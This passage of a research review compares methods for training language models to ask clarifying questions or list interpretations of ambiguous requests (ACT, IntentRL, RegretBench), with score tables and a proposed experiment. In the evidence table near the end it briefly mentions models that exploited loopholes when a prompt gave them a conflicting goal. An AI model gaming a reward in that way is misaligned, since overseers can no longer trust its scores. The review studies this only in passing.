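The hidden intent matters only in the last two steps. If the dataset treats the Louisville question as ambiguous, step 2 rejects "two" even when the user meant the men's team. This prevents lucky guesses from winning, but the model then learns when to ask more from the dataset's labels than from the user's satisfaction. ACT has no separate action for listing answers, and Chen and colleagues call giving both investment figures "overhedging".

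Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately by training Zephyr 7B on 50 conversations from PACIFIC, the dataset of questions about financial documents. The first column below averages the F1 scores for asking and for answering at the right times. The second measures the answers that follow a clarifying question.

| Training | When to ask, F1 | Answers after a question, F1 |
|---|---|---|
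| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| ACT with random actions in the pairs | 63.2 | 32.8 |
| ACT without the model's own responses | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| ACT without the simulated user | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Adding the simulated user raised the first score by less than a point and the second by seven. The conversations with a hidden intent seem to have taught the model to ask useful questions and use the replies, and the labels seem to have taught it when to ask. With 250 training conversations, ACT's lead over fine-tuning in choosing when to ask shrank from 13 points to less than 3.

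The base model also mattered. After the same training on 50 conversations, the score for choosing when to ask was 62.7 for Gemma 2B, 75.7 for Mistral 7B and 82.2 for Zephyr, a further-trained version of Mistral. ACT beat fine-tuning on all three, but its gain on any one model was smaller than the gap between Gemma and Zephyr.

On Abg-CoQA, the dataset of conversations about text passages, ACT timed its clarifying questions better than fine-tuning did only with the smallest training set. After training on 50 conversations, ACT scored 52.3 and fine-tuning scored 44.6. With 100 conversations, ACT scored slightly lower (51.1 and 52.6), and with 250 the two were almost equal (53.3 and 53.5). Given the dataset's proportions of clear and ambiguous questions, a model that never asked for clarification would score about 47. Noisy labels may explain these low scores, since annotator agreement was only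 0.26, compared with 0.62 for PACIFIC.

Even so, with 250 conversations, the final answers scored 75.1 for similarity to the reference answers with ACT and 66.2 with fine-tuning. Training can therefore improve answers without changing when the model asks questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with ten example conversations, was better at choosing when to ask (66.0), but its answers scored only 54.3.

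### The comparison with IntentRL

Saparina and Lapata compare ACT's 75.1 with IntentRL's 83.0 and suggest that listing interpretations at once can work better than asking. The two systems differ in much more than that:

| | ACT | IntentRL |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Zephyr 7B | Qwen3 4B Instruct |
| Training data | 250 conversations | 6,468 questions, with the ambiguous ones repeated |
| Simulated user | Needed | Not needed |
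| What the user receives | One answer, sometimes after questions | Up to five answers |

The amount of data alone could explain much of the eight-point difference. ACT's score rose from 68.8 to 75.1 when Chen and colleagues increased the training set from 50 conversations to 250. They deliberately studied training with little data, so their result doesn't show what ACT could do with the whole dataset. Gemini Pro reached 72.2 with ten examples in its prompt and no training on the task.

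Also, 932 of Abg-CoQA's 1,055 test questions are clear. Even if each meaning of an ambiguous question counts separately, clear questions carry more than three quarters of the weight in the average score. A model that is better at finding facts in a passage would therefore score higher without handling ambiguous questions any better.

The score also doesn't penalize a system for making a user read several answers. Chen and colleagues run each ambiguous question once for every meaning, so a list of answers can satisfy all the simulated users when a single guess can't. If the score compares each reference answer with the closest answer in the list, extra answers can raise it and never lower it. IntentRL gave many extra answers, even to clear questions. The score doesn't penalize ACT for asking questions either, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system would suit a user better.

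The comparison is difficult to repeat under equal conditions because neither the ACT team nor Berant and colleagues have fully released their training code. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) therefore quotes the published scores of those two methods only as context, and tests its own baselines on a single Qwen2.5 base model.

### Listing and asking with the same small model

Saparina and Lapata provide better-controlled evidence in experiments of their own. They trained three base models on Ambrosia, the dataset of database queries. The share of ambiguous questions for which a response contained every reading rose as follows:

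| Base model | Prompted to list | Supervised fine-tuning | IntentRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.8% | 58.8% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.3% | 50.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3% | 64.9% | 71.8% |

Listing several answers therefore isn't specific to Qwen. Much of the gain came from fine-tuning on examples with several answers, without any reward. But this construction doesn't produce lists by itself, because the same reward led mostly to single answers when the ambiguous questions weren't repeated.

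They also tried alternatives to listing interpretations with answers. When the models listed only answers, the fine-tuned model found every reading for 66.4% of Ambrosia's ambiguous questions, nearly as many as the 71.8% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. On Abg-CoQA, the figures were 20.3% and 61.8%, so reinforcement learning helped much more there. Sampling separate answers with an ordinary prompt recovered few of the missing readings, and the untrained model never asked a clarifying question or mentioned ambiguity under that prompt.

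The third alternative was to ask. One model first proposed readings with answers and then wrote a clarifying question. A much larger Qwen model wrote all the replies that users might give, and the small model answered each one. Saparina and Lapata pooled these answers and counted how often they included every correct one:

| Method | Model that proposes readings | Model that asks and answers | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia |
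|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | Untrained Qwen | – | 45.5% | 3.8% |
| List | IntentRL | – | 61.0% | 74.1% |
| Question | None | Untrained Qwen | 36.6% | 8.4% |
| Question | Untrained Qwen | Untrained Qwen | 41.5% | 6.1% |
| Question | IntentRL | Untrained Qwen | 52.9% | 59.5% |
| Question | IntentRL | IntentRL | 55.3% | 63.4% |

Training a model to list possible readings also made it better at asking clarifying questions, at least when the procedure required a question. Most of the improvement came from proposing better readings, since replacing the untrained model in the later steps added only 2 to 4 points.

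Listing still did better than asking, but the simulated users had no hidden intents. A larger model wrote their replies with access to the readings that the small model had proposed in the first step. If the small model missed the women's team, the larger one was unlikely to write a reply from a user who meant it. A real user could say "Neither, I meant the women's team", and getting that correction is one of the main advantages of asking. The test also left out clear questions and included no model trained to ask, so it doesn't show which training construction would work better.

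Training the model to list several answers did not harm its general abilities. Its scores on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge changed by less than a point. Those tests don't measure whether it now gives several answers to ordinary requests outside the training tasks.

### A benchmark that accepts only one intent

A benchmark can favor asking just as a coverage score favors listing. RegretBench, which Ta and colleagues built by turning existing datasets into hidden intents, scores each conversation as

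$$R = U - C - P$$

where $U$ is 1 if the model's final choice matches the hidden intent and 0 otherwise. $C$ is the price of the tokens the model writes. $P$ adds penalties for problems such as questions that don't separate the possible intents, or questions asked after the user's meaning is clear.

On RegretBench, the response "The men's team has two, the women's team none" gets no credit because it lists answers instead of choosing a single intent. In Berant and colleagues' episodes, the same response could be scored as fully accurate because the simulated user picks out the relevant part. A model trained to list answers could therefore do badly on RegretBench even if users found them helpful.

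Ta and colleagues tested existing models and trained none. The models could ask up to five questions. On the benchmark's questions about facts, some of the results were:

| Model | Intents identified | Questions per conversation | Token cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
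| K2Think V2 | 0.74 | 4.1 | 4.58 | −4.24 |
| K2-V2 | 0.39 | 0.0 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout identified about the same share of intents, but Llama asked nearly twice as many questions and incurred more penalties. K2Think V2 asked the most questions, but its extremely low reward of −4.24 comes almost entirely from the length of its text. With Gemini's token penalty, its reward would have been about 0.21, which is still low. Some of the published penalties are inconsistent with the rewards, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

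Ta and colleagues also compare each model with a planning program that works directly with the possible intents and the questions that separate them. On their scale, 0 means the model did as well as the planner and 1 means it did no better than answering immediately. Gemini scored 0.56 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.58. On product searches, the best of three models scored 0.99, so its questions brought almost no overall benefit. This may be partly because only one product counted as correct for each request.

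Difficult users made the conversations longer. With cooperative users, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 1.1 questions on average, identified 71% of intents and earned a reward of 0.57. With vague users it asked 2.0 questions and its reward fell to 0.43. With users who sometimes contradicted themselves it asked 2.3 and its reward fell to 0.40. It identified 67% of intents in both cases. Llama 4 Maverick identified about 77% of intents with all three kinds of user, but when users contradicted themselves, its average number of questions rose from 1.6 to 2.5 and its reward fell from 0.56 to 0.49. If training allows only one question, the model cannot practise recovering from vague or contradictory replies.

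### Models that recognise ambiguity but rarely ask

The design of a test can greatly change how often a model asks clarifying questions, even with no change in training. GPT-4.1 asked 1.2 questions per conversation on RegretBench, but in the tests by Su and Cardie it asked for clarification on only 0.3% of ambiguous questions. For RegretBench, Ta and colleagues kept only requests whose ambiguity is visible in the wording, and their published prompt examples have the model mark each response as a question or an answer, which shows it that asking is an option. Su and Cardie simply had the model answer.

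The gap between recognising ambiguity, when told to judge it, and asking about it varied between models. Without retrieved passages, the results for six of the ten were:

| Model | Ambiguous questions it recognised | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
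| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. Its requests therefore don't show that it acted on the ambiguity it could recognise. When it was given relevant passages, its rate of asking for clarification on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, while its accuracy on them rose from 43.7% to 57.2%. A passage can make one reading easier to answer without showing that the user meant that reading.

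These figures support the claim that the models rarely ask for clarification, but they don't show that the models silently guess the rest of the time. GPT-5 nano labelled the responses and had no category for lists or stated assumptions, so an answer that covered both Louisville teams would count as a direct answer. The labels are also inconsistent. GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of ambiguous questions and almost never asked or refused, yet GPT-5 nano labelled only 91.7% of its responses as answers without a question or refusal. That discrepancy is larger than any of the asking rates in the table.

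Making such models ask more often wouldn't necessarily help. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, an untrained model that asked at the wrong times earned a reward of 0.486, while never asking earned 0.584. The two had almost the same accuracy, so asking added penalties with little or no gain in accuracy. One trained model asked in every ambiguous episode and in no clear ones, and earned 0.938. A test that reports only how often a model asks would not show whether it asks at the right times.

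### Predicted and observed habits

The table below rates the evidence for each habit. Strong evidence comes from trained models and a comparison that changes little besides the relevant part of the training or reward. Moderate evidence also comes from trained models, but the comparison leaves other explanations open. Weak evidence comes from untrained models or from tests that don't measure the habit directly.

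| Construction and grading rule | Habit the reward predicts | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden intent, graded on the final answer, no penalty for questions | Asking whenever a reply improves the answer, even about clear requests | Zhang, Knox and Choi's models asked more after DPO, but their choices were little better than random | Moderate |
| Hidden intent, with penalties for questions and words | Asking, listing or guessing, depending on the penalties | One trained Gemma model asked less as questions became costlier and listed less as words did | Strong |
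| Hidden intent, with labels for when to ask (ACT) | Asking where the labels call for it | Better timing than fine-tuning on PACIFIC, but on Abg-CoQA only with the smallest training set | Strong on PACIFIC only |
| Hidden intent, with a correction turn | Stating an assumption, if users then notice more mistakes | REVOIR asked less when users could correct it, but involved no training | Weak |
| One reference answer and nobody to ask | Guessing what the annotator or programmer chose | Coding tests reject valid patches, but nobody measured guessing after training on them | Weak |
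| Several readings, any correct answer earns full reward | Answering the easiest reading | Some models exploited loopholes when a prompt gave them a conflicting goal | Weak |
| Several readings, coverage on ambiguous requests and precision on clear ones | Listing, with longer lists when ambiguous requests dominate training | IntentRL listed on three base models and mostly stopped when the training mix changed | Strong |
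| Several readings, answer-level F1 | Listing only answers that are likely enough to be right | A²Search gave 1.51 answers per question, but its format also allowed lists | Moderate |
| Several readings, fixed number of answers | Filling every place in the list | Puri and colleagues' models did so, but the format required it | Weak as evidence about the reward |

The strong results show that penalties, labels and the training mix can change a model's behavior, but each result concerns one way of building ambiguous tasks. None compares a model trained on tasks with one hidden intent to the same model trained on tasks with several correct readings.

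### The missing experiment

Such an experiment would start with two copies of one base model and one set of requests with known readings. Ambrosia would work well because its databases supply the facts and running a query gives a reliable grade. Half of the requests should be ambiguous and half clear, so that the coverage and precision rewards don't favor a model that always lists several answers or one that always gives a single answer.

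To train the first copy, the program would draw a new hidden intent in each episode and give it to a simulated user. For the second, it would accept every reading and grade coverage. The prompt, training algorithm, amount of training and penalties would be the same. A third copy, trained only on the clear requests, would show how much of any improvement comes from practice at writing queries.

All three copies would then take both tests on new requests, one using conversations with a hidden intent and the other grading single responses on coverage. A third test would use an ordinary prompt that doesn't mention ambiguity, with a user available to reply. The researchers would count guesses, questions, lists and stated assumptions separately for ambiguous and clear requests. This would measure each copy's habits without a score that favors one kind of response.

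The experiment needs at least two penalties for questions. With the values used earlier for the Louisville request, the penalty is 0.1 for a question and 0.2 for an extra answer. The hidden-intent copy should learn to ask, which earns 0.9, and the several-readings copy should learn to list answers. If the penalty for a question is 0.25 instead, asking earns 0.75 in the hidden-intent episode and listing earns 0.8, so both copies should learn to list. An experiment with only the higher penalty could find no difference between the constructions even if both copies had learned the behavior that earned the most reward.

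The researchers would also need several training runs and a larger test set. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, a single GRPO run that stopped asking second questions caused most of the variation between runs. Ambrosia has only 131 ambiguous test questions, so a difference between asking 40% and 50% of the time is about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 400 questions, the same difference would be nearly three standard errors.

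A brief search of papers published since June 2025 found no experiment that trains one model under both constructions. Saparina and Lapata have released their code, data and models, which provide part of what such an experiment needs. They also suggest adapting their method to train models to ask clarifying questions, with a reward that includes a simulated user's replies and the final answers, but leave this to future work.
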